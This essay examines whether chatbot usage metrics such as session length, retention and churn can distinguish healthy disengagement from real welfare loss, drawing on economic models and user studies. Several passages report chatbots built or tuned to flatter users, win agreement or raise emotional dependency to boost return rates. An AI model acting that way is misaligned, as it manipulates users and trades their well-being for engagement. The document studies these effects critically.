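# Telling user attrition apart from real welfare loss in conversational AI metrics

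## What do usage numbers record, and what counts as a loss of welfare?

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, include general assistants such as ChatGPT, companions such as Replika and Character.AI that play a friend or a lover, and a smaller group of products that offer mental health support. Companies often swap the underlying model, tighten a safety rule or adjust the tone, and afterwards some people use the chatbot less or stop using it. The company can see the drop in its data within days, but the drop doesn't show whether those people are better or worse off. They may have stopped needing the chatbot or broken a habit they disliked, or they may have lost help they had come to depend on.

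### From log entries to metrics

Usage data start as a log with one row for each message, tap or payment, and each row includes an account number and a time. Companies and researchers turn those rows into a few standard figures, and they make more choices in doing so than are apparent from the figures.

*Engagement* is how much people use a product while they have it. The simplest measure is the number of messages sent. Counting sessions requires a rule for how long a gap between messages ends a session. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, put messages in the same conversation if they came within five minutes of each other, so a user who paused for ten minutes started a new conversation. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) divides the total number of sessions by the number of users, so a few very heavy users can raise the average. It also counts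 how many days each person used the system in a seven-day window.

These measures can give different results for the same people. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of mindfulness training informed by dialectical behavior therapy, compared two chatbots over thirty days. Users of the specialized chatbot sent about two and a half times as many messages on average (117.9 against 46.3) but typed only a fifth more text. A report could therefore present engagement as much higher or only slightly higher, depending on which measure it used. The researchers declined to treat any of these figures as a measure of clinical response.

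*Retention* is the share of users who come back within a set period, but definitions differ on when they must return. *Sports Agent* (2026), on a chatbot for querying sports data, counts people who return exactly seven days after their first active date. *SkillChain* (2026), on a shopping assistant, counts those who return at any point within an observation window. Someone who first tries a chatbot on a Monday and uses it again on Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, but not the following Monday, counts as retained under the window rule but not under the exact-day rule. Companies also choose among daily, weekly and monthly return, and OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) lists all three among the things the company watches.

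*Attrition*, which companies also call churn, means people stopping or sharply reducing use, for whatever reason. It appears in the log only as an absence of activity, so the analyst has to decide when it began. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) dated drop-off to the first weekly message that went 48 hours without a reply, so a participant who answered on the third day had already dropped out by that rule. People also return after long absences. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions. Of the seven who had broken up with the companion, five later went back. One man in the study returned to his platform after about a year.

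One person can also have different departure dates in different logs. Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, follows a woman called Ayrin who spent up to 56 hours a week with a ChatGPT persona named Leo. By the end of March 2025 she was barely using it, but she paid $200 a month until she canceled in June. MiniMax, the company behind the companion app Talkie, reports active and paying users separately in its stock-market listing document. It had about 27.6 million monthly active users on average in the first nine months of 2025, and about 1.77 million paying users.

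Usage can fall even when the product doesn't change. In the nutrition trial, every engagement measure fell over the seven weeks in every group. Some of the drop after an update therefore comes from people who would have left anyway.

A *sentiment signal* is expressed feeling about the product. It enters the data when someone taps a thumbs-down, leaves a star rating, complains to support or posts in a forum, or when software labels the emotion in a message. It doesn't capture users who say nothing. Warm feeling is also poor evidence of a good outcome. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), researchers coded messages from people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Affection and engagement were both high in these conversations,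 even though they went badly.

All four are *proxy metrics* when used to judge welfare, meaning that they are easy to measure and stand in for something that is hard to measure. Companies face a similar problem with revenue. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese news article, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told staff in December 2026 to aim directly at revenue rather than at "proxy metrics" such as weekly active users, which still have to be turned into revenue. If the number of users is an indirect measure of revenue, which a company can at least audit, it is surely an even less direct measure of how users' lives are going.

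### Meanings of welfare

*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers use the word in this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. It differs from how much the person likes or uses a product. There is little agreement beyond this definition, and four meanings matter for chatbots.

Welfare can mean felt experience. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Statisticians measure something close to this as affect, a person's feelings at a particular time. Welfare can also mean life satisfaction, a person's judgment of their life as a whole. The OECD (2025), whose guidelines advise national statistics offices, treats affect and life satisfaction as distinct components of subjective well-being. It adds a third, eudaimonia, the sense that one's activities are worthwhile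 and that one is competent and free. It regards subjective well-being as only one part of a good life, alongside health, income and social connections.

Welfare can also mean getting what one wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists adopted this idea because pleasure is hard to measure in other people, while choices can be observed and appear to reveal preferences. Treating retention as a sign of benefit follows the same reasoning, since people who come back have chosen to. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged the simple version of this view with the case of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning, and suffering if the desire goes unmet. If welfare depends only on how many desires are satisfied, each dose makes the addict's life better, which most people would deny. Defenders of the desire view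 reply that desires about the shape of one's whole life should take priority, or that what counts is what a person would want if fully informed. Some such amendment is hard to avoid for chatbots, because a product can help create the desire it then satisfies. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes this point about platforms that learn which emotional states increase engagement or make leaving psychologically difficult. On the amended view, a user benefits from getting what they would want on reflection.

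The last meaning is functioning in daily life, such as sleeping, studying, working and keeping up with friends. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly define well-being as support for a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, rather than a momentary lift in mood. They add that platforms rarely observe what happens after a conversation ends. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, had to collect data on sleep quality and relationship satisfaction separately from the logs that recorded sessions and minutes. One objection to judging people's welfare by how they function is that an outsider decides what is good for them. The objection is serious when the outsider is a company, but counting people's control over their own lives as part of their welfare partly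 answers it.

These meanings can diverge widely, as they did for one of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, a 21-year-old student who had been with a Character.AI companion for between six and twelve months. The companion made her feel better by calming her when she broke down before an exam and raising her confidence with compliments. Her functioning had improved in one way and worsened in another. She said the companion had taught her to be patient with her own anger and other people's, but that she now found it difficult to comfort anyone who was having a hard time. On reflection, she wanted to end the relationship. She called it an addiction, felt guilty about it and was trying to break away. We don't know how she would have rated her life as a whole. If an update had driven her off the app, she would have lost a source of comfort but got what she said she wanted, so anyone who reports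 that users gained or lost welfare has to say which kind.

### Losses, and the people who leave or stay

A chatbot update causes a user a *welfare loss* if the user's welfare at some later date, W₁, is lower than it would have been on that date without the update, W₀. Nobody ever observes both values for one person. Using the user's welfare before the update in place of W₀ can mislead in either direction. A student whose exams finish in the week of the update will probably feel better however the chatbot has changed. Someone going through a divorce may feel worse even if the update helped them.

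Whether a change looks like a loss of welfare can also depend on when it is measured. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One man who had been spending hours at a time with his chatbot noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back. His welfare might have measured lower that week than before he cut back, but higher six months later.

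*Healthy disengagement* means using a chatbot less, or leaving it, without being worse off as a result. When an update prompts someone to leave, the comparison has to be with the old version, because they may be right to abandon the spoiled chatbot and still be worse off than if the update had never come. *Degraded support* is a change that makes a chatbot less able to give help that benefited its users. The term describes the product and doesn't measure how much users lose, since those who quickly find equally good help elsewhere may suffer no lasting loss, while those who stay may suffer a large one.

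People stop using conversational AI for at least four kinds of reasons. One is that they no longer need it. An 18-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study turned to his AI companion during exam revision and lost interest once the exams were over. A 20-year-old woman who started using one after a breakup deleted the app about two months later because she was seeing her friends and no longer needed the distraction.

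Other users leave to end a habit they regret. One teenager whose post appears in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quit Character.AI after realizing they had spent a whole summer talking to it. Others leave because they find something better, usually a person. Another teenager in the same paper got a boyfriend and no longer saw a reason to role-play with a bot.

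Some users lose support they needed. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports on a woman who had created a shy, introverted AI friend on the app Xingye. Policy changes gradually altered his character, and she compared giving him up to "suddenly losing a close friend". Another participant, whose AI boyfriend had broken down, never tried such a relationship again. This kind of grief became widely visible when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o.

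One user can have several reasons for leaving. Ayrin drifted away from Leo partly because an update had made Leo too agreeable to be a useful critic, and partly because she had made human friends who were awake at all hours. The first reason is a loss of support, and the second is a better substitute. She said that "a lot of things were happening at once", and even she may not be able to say which of them would have been enough.

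A fifth group is worse off but stays, so it is never counted among the people who leave. Vecchione and colleagues warn against taking continued use as evidence of trust or acceptance. Several of the people they followed had given up therapy because of its cost, and one woman said she had nobody to talk to and wished she did. Such people have little reason to leave when a chatbot gets worse, because they have nowhere else to go. A 22-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study may be an example. His companion on ChatGPT kept losing track of earlier conversations, and after an argument with his mother he could not be bothered to explain everything again. He still considered the relationship ongoing.

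Interviews with 16 and 18 people, and posts by teenagers who chose to write them, show that users like these exist, but not how common each kind is. Whether an update did good or harm depends on those proportions. Suppose an update causes 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 weekly users to leave, and that we could score each person's welfare against what it would have been without the update. In case A, 90 of those who leave gain one point each and 10 lose five each. In case B, 40 gain one point each and 60 lose five each.

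| | Leavers who gain | Leavers who lose | Total for leavers | Total if each stayer also loses half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 90 × 1 = 90 | 10 × 5 = 50 | +40 | −410 |
| Case B | 40 × 1 = 40 | 60 × 5 = 300 | −260 | −710 |

Attrition is 10 percent in both cases. With these scores, the total for the leavers turns negative once 17 of the 100 are worse off, and a count of departures can't show whether an update has reached that point. Even the positive total in case A doesn't show that ten people are five points worse off, and the small gains of the other ninety do nothing for them.

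The last column adds the 900 who stayed, whom the company would still record as 900 weekly users even if the update made them worse off. If each of them lost half a point, their total loss would be 450 points, far more than the leavers gained or lost in either case. Even a loss of one-twentieth of a point each would total 45 points, which outweighs the leavers' gain of 40 and would turn case A into a net loss.

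## Can engagement and retention data alone separate the two?

Counting departures can't distinguish healthy disengagement from a loss of welfare, but a company's logs also record the length of every session before and after an update, both for users who left and for those who stayed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model that shows why even a complete record of this kind can be insufficient. The model was developed with social media and video feeds in mind, and it makes the generous assumption that the platform only wants its users to be happy. The platform still goes wrong because it has to infer what people want from what they do.

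### Two selves, one session length

The model splits a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of it, like a party guest reaching for one more potato chip. The reflective self looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as what the person really wants, which is close to the amended desire view of welfare. Four quantities describe the user's situation:

- *v*, the value: what the reflective self gains on average from an item it still wants.
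- *q*, the span: the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness: the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.
- *W*, the outside option: what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else. (It has nothing to do with the welfare levels W₀ and W₁ above.)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It then takes in items until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user can't always stop there. If the last item hooked the impulsive self, another follows, and the session runs on until an item fails to hook it. That adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, and the expected session length is

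T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item brings v and costs W, because the user gives up something else to have it. Each unwanted item brings nothing and still costs W. The expected net utility of a session is therefore

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both T and S are zero.

If v = 4, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.8, the user has five wanted items and four unwanted ones, nine in all. The wanted items yield 5 × 3 = 15 and the unwanted ones subtract 4, for a net of 11. If an update then cuts the average session from nine items to six, at least three different changes could explain the drop.

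| | v | q | p | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 15 − 4 = 11 |
| Less moreish | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 15 − 1 = 14 |
| Shorter span | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Shorter span, higher value | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 18 − 4 = 14 |

If the company removed some of the hooks that kept people scrolling or typing, the user gains three points. If the product became less useful, so that the user runs out of reasons to continue after two items instead of five, the user loses nine. The last row describes a product that does in two items what used to take five, and does it better, as a chatbot might if it answered a question properly the first time.

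Looking beyond the average doesn't help. A session consists of one item, plus any further wanted items, plus any unwanted ones. The numbers of further wanted items and unwanted items follow the same kind of probability distribution, with q setting one and p the other, and the log contains only their sum. Swapping the values of p and q therefore leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. If a company plotted a billion sessions from the "less moreish" product and a billion from the "shorter span" product, the plots would match. Statisticians say that such data don't *identify* p and q, meaning that more than one pair of values fits equally well and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which pair is right.

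The difficulty extends beyond feeds. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that if an agent may be irrational, behavior alone doesn't reveal what it wants, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. Someone who chats until two in the morning may love chatting or be bad at stopping. Both explanations fit the usage log because each combines a set of wants with a degree of self-control that would produce the same behavior.

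Session length can still be a good guide to welfare under some conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, the content that produces the longest sessions is also close to the best for users. They compare such a platform to a host who keeps refilling the salad bowl. But a company must already know that its content meets these conditions, because it can't learn this from session lengths.

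### When the user leaves altogether

The same ambiguity affects departures. With the starting values, S equals 20 − 9W, so the user quits once W rises above about 2.2, perhaps because they have made friends or found a therapist. The user also quits if W stays at 1 and q drops below 0.25. At q = 0.2, the chatbot is so much less useful that a session would yield 3.75, less than the 4 the user would give up for it. If either change is sudden, the log contains nine-item sessions followed by no further sessions.

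Net utility is zero in both cases, but the two users aren't equally well off. S measures only what the product adds to the life the user would otherwise have, so we must compare totals whenever W changes. Suppose an evening has room for 50 items and the user spends any remaining time on the outside option. Before any change, the total is 50 × 1 + 11 = 61. If the user quits because W rises to 2.5, the total is 125, but if the user quits because q falls to 0.2, it is 50.

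Gradual changes would leave more evidence in the data. As q falls, sessions shrink from nine items toward five before the user gives up, whereas a slow rise in W doesn't change their length before the user stops coming. But shrinking sessions before a departure don't necessarily mean that support is failing, because q depends on the user as well as on the product. A student whose exams are ending has less and less to ask, and her sessions would shrink in the same way even if the chatbot were as good as ever.

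Rising moreishness lengthens sessions while lowering the user's net utility. With v at 4 and q at 0.8, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9 lengthens the average session from 6 items to 9 to 14 and reduces net utility from 14 to 11 to 6. When p reaches 0.9375, the average session is 20 items long, 15 of them unwanted, and net utility is exactly zero. Beyond that, the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, sessions lengthen as moreishness rises for as long as the user gets any net benefit from the product, so they are longest when that benefit reaches zero.

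A company that used session length to guide its decisions would see its best figures just before it lost the user. It would probably blame its most recent change, but by the definition of welfare loss used here, that would be mostly wrong. That small change did the user almost no harm because the user had almost nothing left to lose after the damage done earlier, while session length was still rising.

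Moreishness isn't always bad in the model. A warmer chatbot may be both more pleasant to talk to and harder to leave. If value rises along with moreishness, say v = 3 + p with q still at 0.8, net utility climbs until p is about 0.55 and then declines, while sessions keep lengthening until p is about 0.94. Engagement and welfare rise together while p is below about 0.55, so a company that had checked the relationship in that range might keep trusting it after welfare has started to fall.

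### How well does the model fit a chatbot?

The model treats items as independent draws from the same distribution, which is a tolerable simplification for short videos but a poor description of a conversation, where each reply depends on the ones before. A conversation about whether to leave a job may be worth nothing until the tenth message and a great deal then. Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed a variation in which each item is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and found that users behave in much the same way as in the original model, but they didn't consider value that builds up.

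Moreishness also works differently when the user has to type. In an extension of the model, users must choose the next item from a menu, and having to choose interrupts the impulsive self. Writing a message is a choice of this kind, so one might expect p to be low for chatbots. But a reply that ends with a question or an endearment raises p, and the earlier finding that conversations lengthen after romantic messages suggests that this effect can be strong. Nobody has estimated p for a chatbot in any of the work discussed here.

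A more consequential assumption is that the reflective self knows how often it will get stuck and stays away if a visit isn't worth it. It doesn't need to know p or q, only what a visit is worth to it on average. So in the model, nobody who keeps visiting would be better off without the product. Real users may misjudge what a visit is worth, and the model leaves out those who keep visiting at a loss as a result. For example, a session with the degraded product (q = 0.2) yields −0.25, but a user who believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.8 expects to gain 2.75 from each visit and keeps coming back.

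Kleinberg and colleagues' model also leaves out habit. They note that, unlike formal models of addiction, it doesn't let past consumption change what a person gets from consuming and from abstaining. The omission matters most for companion chatbots. If long evenings with a chatbot led someone to neglect their friends, W might fall from 1 to 0.5 while sessions stayed at nine items. Net utility would rise from 11 to 15.5 because the user would give up less by chatting. The product would therefore look more valuable, even though the user's total over the 50-item evening would drop from 61 to 40.5.

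These objections weaken the claims that people quit once they have nothing to gain and that those who stay are benefiting. Both claims depend heavily on people having foresight and on their outside lives staying fixed, so I wouldn't apply them to chatbots. For example, a teenager might use Character.AI all summer and later regret it. The claim that session lengths can't identify welfare holds up much better. If two explanations fit the same log in a simple model, they also fit it in any richer model that includes the simple one as a special case. Adding habits, false beliefs and dependence between messages introduces more hidden quantities, so the analyst has more explanations to choose from.

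### Recovering the hidden values with other data

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways besides measuring session lengths for a company to learn what kind of product it has. One is to ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with how much they do spend. The gap is p/(1 − p), the number of unwanted items. In the example, users of both products have six items, so no amount of session-length data can separate the two cases. The survey question can, because users of the less moreish product want five items, while users of the product with the shorter span want two.

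The same question doesn't distinguish a chatbot that has become less useful from one that now does the job better in fewer steps, because users want two items and have six in both cases. The company needs some measure of value, such as a rating after the session, to tell them apart. A small gap between wanted and actual time isn't a good target either, because the gap is smallest when people don't use the product.

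Design changes can serve as tests. If the app inserts a pause, users who still want to go on will do so, and those who were merely hooked get a chance to leave. A pause before a randomly chosen item would lead about 17 percent of users to leave the less moreish product, where one item in six is unwanted, and 67 percent to leave the one with the shorter span, where four in six are. Autoplay should have the opposite effect and lengthen sessions most where content is moreish. The ordinary log records these responses, but interpreting them requires a prior belief about what a pause does to people, and Kleinberg and colleagues state explicitly that such beliefs can't come from the data alone. With a companion chatbot, the belief is open to doubt, since someone in distress might leave at a pause because it felt like a rejection.

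### What return visits add

People decide to open an app while they are doing something else, with no half-finished conversation to keep them there. If they decide more reflectively at that moment than when they are choosing whether to continue, return visits should be a better indicator of welfare than minutes spent. This is one reason a company might prefer to track daily or weekly return, as OpenAI does.

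The two-selves model supports this up to a point. Suppose the outside option, W, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 4 each day, and the user opens the app only on days when a session is worth it. The break-even value of W is the total value of a session divided by its length. Before the update that is 20/9, or about 2.2, so the user visits on 56 percent of days. This rises to 83 percent with the less moreish product and falls to 33 percent with the shorter span. Sessions are six items long in both cases, but visit frequency now distinguishes them, since it rises when the user is better off and falls when the user is worse off.

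The two cases can look the same if the user's life outside the product changes too. Suppose the product became less moreish *and* the user's outside options improved, so that W now ranges from 0 to 10. This user is better off in both respects, but visits on 33 percent of days for sessions averaging six items, just like the user whose support got worse. A company could rule out this explanation by giving the update to a random half of its users, since outside life would then be about equally good in the two halves. Comparing logs from before and after a general release wouldn't rule it out.

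In practice the decision to return isn't purely reflective either, as anyone who has picked up a phone without meaning to will know. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, all at Meta, tried to separate the two motives by their timing. They assumed that each session raises the chance of another visit in two ways. An impulsive pull is strong at first and fades quickly, while a pull that comes from having found the session useful fades slowly. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate of visits at a given moment is

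λ = μ + the sum, over all past sessions, of α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and s is the time since the session in question. That session directly prompts α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the session contained. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the usefulness effect fades at a slower rate, β₂.

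Agarwal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions only one set of values fits the pattern of visits, so return times can identify what session lengths leave undetermined. This works because impulsive returns tend to come sooner than useful ones. The paper's simulations used β₁ = 4 for impulsive returns and β₂ = 1 for useful ones. If we read these as rates per day and assume that a session prompts equal numbers of both, 63 percent of the impulsive returns but only 22 percent of the useful ones come within six hours. About three-quarters of the returns in those six hours are then impulsive, while about 95 percent of those after the first day are useful.

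Much therefore depends on the time window. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, trained a classifier in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* to predict whether a user of a deployed assistant would start a new session within six hours. They combined its scores with other steps to forecast which versions of the assistant would raise engagement in live experiments. On 113 later comparisons, the system never forecast a clear rise where the experiment found a clear fall, or the reverse. It forecasts engagement impressively, but Li and colleagues warn that a return within six hours gets the same label whether the assistant helped or failed. People who return after a failure aren't necessarily acting on impulse, since someone who got a bad answer may deliberately come back to ask again.

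Waiting longer helps only if Agarwal and colleagues are right that the unhelpful pull fades first. Their method finds a fast component and a slow one, but they assume, rather than learn from the data, that the slow one is utility. Their simulations confirm that the method can't tell the two apart if they fade at the same speed. If craving outlasts usefulness, the method labels them the wrong way round. They acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. The student in Chen and Hiniker's study who called her companion an addiction had used it for at least six months, so a method that treats lasting return as benefit would classify her as benefiting.

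Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together, and argue that return data should at least point in the right direction on average. This seems reasonable for a video service, where people do tire of clickbait, but it is less convincing for a product that remembers its users and tells them it has missed them. There is also evidence that people sometimes return more to what they like less.

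The proof also assumes that what a user sees in a session doesn't depend on when that user came before. Chatbots with memory are likely to violate this, because they build each conversation on earlier ones. The method also needs a lot of data. All the tests used artificial visits generated from the model itself, and the one that varied the fading speeds used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. A real person having ten sessions a day would take about 280 years to produce as many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike, but people who behave alike can differ in how they are doing, and those are the people the method needs to tell apart.

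Return visits aren't an independent check on session length. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared sessions on a content recommendation platform above and below nine thresholds between 2 and 38 minutes. At every threshold, people came back sooner after the longer sessions, with a median difference of about 2.7 hours at the 20-minute mark. Either good sessions or a strong craving might cause both the length and the early return, so the two measures may agree simply because they share a cause.

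The most direct evidence from a chatbot comes from *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) by Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, who work mainly at Slingshot AI, the company behind the mental-health chatbot Ash. They had software choose among candidate replies according to different goals, played the conversations out with simulated users, and used a separate model to predict whether each user would return. One goal combined 26 signals, including signs that the user had gained an insight. Another rewarded only getting the user to agree. The agreement goal achieved 95 percent of the combined goal's improvement in predicted return, but it made signs of insight rarer, while the combined goal made them slightly more common. Under the agreement goal, users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute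 the drop in expressed distress, which could look like an improvement, to users disclosing less.

So two chatbots that behave very differently toward people in difficulty could have almost the same retention figures. The users were simulated and the returns predicted, and Zhu and colleagues trust their predictions to rank the goals but not to give exact sizes, so the 95 percent figure shouldn't be relied on heavily. They tested a version trained on the combined goal with real users, about 6,700 in each group. Return after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and signs of insight also rose. They never released the agreement-only version because it might have hurt people. The live test shows that retention and apparent benefit can rise together, but not how often one rises without the other. Slingshot uses retention because depression questionnaires are a burden that many users don't complete,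 while the log records every return automatically.

Users may also refuse something they enjoy in order to change what a system offers them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to engage and whose impulsive self decides for how long, while an algorithm learns from the result. For example, a listener may want calm music for work but get absorbed in songs by a favorite singer. If those songs hold the listener twice as long as calm ones, the algorithm will keep offering them until the listener turns them down more than half the time. Someone who ignores a chatbot for a week after it becomes too flattering might likewise be trying to change its behavior, but in the log they would look like someone losing interest.

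Later work has partly moved away from inferring welfare from behavior alone. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item two hidden scores, one for *enrichment*, the lasting good it does, and one for *temptation*, its immediate appeal. Both scores influence what people choose and how they rate it afterward, but Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment counts for more in the rating, because people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. An item that people often choose but rate poorly is therefore probably tempting and not very enriching. The assumption is plausible for films, the source of their real-world data, but less so for a companion chatbot that users rate in the middle of an affectionate exchange. People who have left also give no ratings at all.

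Anwar and colleagues also include the outside option, which leads them to a conclusion that return rates could never support. For a student putting off revision for an important exam, almost anything on the platform is worth less than studying, so the best the system can do for her is recommend nothing tempting, or nothing at all, and let her leave.

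## Does wanting to come back show that a chatbot is helping?

A user who returns to a chatbot may not have enjoyed the last visit. People usually want more of what they enjoy, but psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. Wanting can persist after liking fades, as with a gambler who no longer enjoys the machines but keeps playing. If chatbots have this effect, some of the most regular users will enjoy them less each month, and the company will still count those users as successes.

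### A month with warmer and colder models

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking, wanting and health in the same people. They first built a chatbot whose warmth they could adjust. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer makes the model more "relationship-seeking", and subtracting it makes the model less so. A relationship-seeking reply might joke, claim feelings or past experiences, confide in the user or show an interest in the friendship. They set the vector's strength with a multiplier, λ, using five values from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model)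 to +1 (very warm).

The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can get a model to depart from its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Each participant therefore experienced a fairly constant level of warmth.

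The two trials included 3,534 British adults. In the longer one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned them a value of λ, a type of topic (their own emotional lives or government policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

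In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people getting used to the cold versions. Engagement ratings for the warm versions never fell below those for the cold ones, but people didn't find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

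Wanting rose instead of fading. Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it to measure wanting. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. Over the month it rose with every version, by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. People who had used a warm version were nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them was declining.

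Participants also filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. Warmth made no detectable difference to their scores. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small effects. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more during each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the weeks.

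Kirk and colleagues made a change that left people sadder to stop and keener on AI companions, without measurably improving their health. This is good evidence against treating a wish to return as a sign of benefit. It isn't evidence of harm, because the same narrow interval also excludes a sizable loss. Exposure was also small, since twenty ten-minute sessions total a little over three hours, less than Ayrin spent with her ChatGPT persona on an average day in her heaviest week.

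The choice of topic produced a sharper contrast. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.6 points higher than policy debaters on reliance, which combines wishing to talk to the AI between sessions with having acted on what it told them. Yet they rated the conversations 4.3 points less helpful and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Part of the difference in reliance is probably trivial, since advice about a marriage is easier to act on than an argument about government policy. The emotional talkers also may not have been harmed. Their emotional health was no different from that of people who had only one conversation, while the policy debaters' had improved by the same comparison. But the people who had one conversation were in a separate trial, and participants weren't randomly assigned between the trials, so this evidence is weaker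 than the rest.

Engagement, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth level (λ) of about 0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. A company that adjusted warmth based on engagement would therefore probably raise it toward 0.5, where users were saddest to leave.

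### Could the four profiles serve as a test?

Averages can hide opposite reactions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated the trends in each participant's liking and sadness, and grouped participants by whether each measure rose or fell.

| Profile | Liking | Sadness when the week's conversations ended | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Signals of dependency | Falling | Rising | 23.0% |
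| Healthy satiation | Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Aligned disengagement | Falling | Falling | 18.1% |

If rising sadness leads people to return, the first two groups would look the same in a retention figure, although a third of the people in them like the chatbot less and less. The satiated group would look like lost customers, even though they like the chatbot more than when they started. The profiles are attractive as a measurement tool because two short survey questions would distinguish these groups, which the two-selves model could not do with session lengths.

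Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warm model makes the dependency profile more common. They reported the result as a *number needed to harm*, which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. Epidemiologists calculate it as 1 divided by the difference in risk. It was 23 for warm versus cold models, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with their odds ratio, this implies that roughly 21 percent of people with a cold model and 25 percent of people with a warm one had the profile. The number was also 23 for emotional versus political topics. It fell to 11 when they compared people who had both a warm model and emotional topics with people who had neither, which implies that roughly 27 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second had the profile.

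The estimate of 11 is fairly secure, but the estimate of 23 for warmth is not. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, so an ordinary 95 percent interval would run from almost no extra cases to about one in every 12 people. The word "harm" is also too strong, because the health results compare the randomized groups and don't establish that people with the dependency profile ended the month worse off than anyone else.

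Among people who spent a month debating policy with a chatbot steered to be cold, 18 percent still showed signals of dependency. The rate was 27 percent among those who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot. If the 18 percent rate applies to them as well, two-thirds of their cases would have arisen without the warmth or the emotional conversation. The overall rate of 23 percent is not alarming either, because it is lower than chance would predict. Liking fell for 41 percent of participants and sadness rose for 68 percent, so 28 percent would have shown both if the two trends were unrelated.

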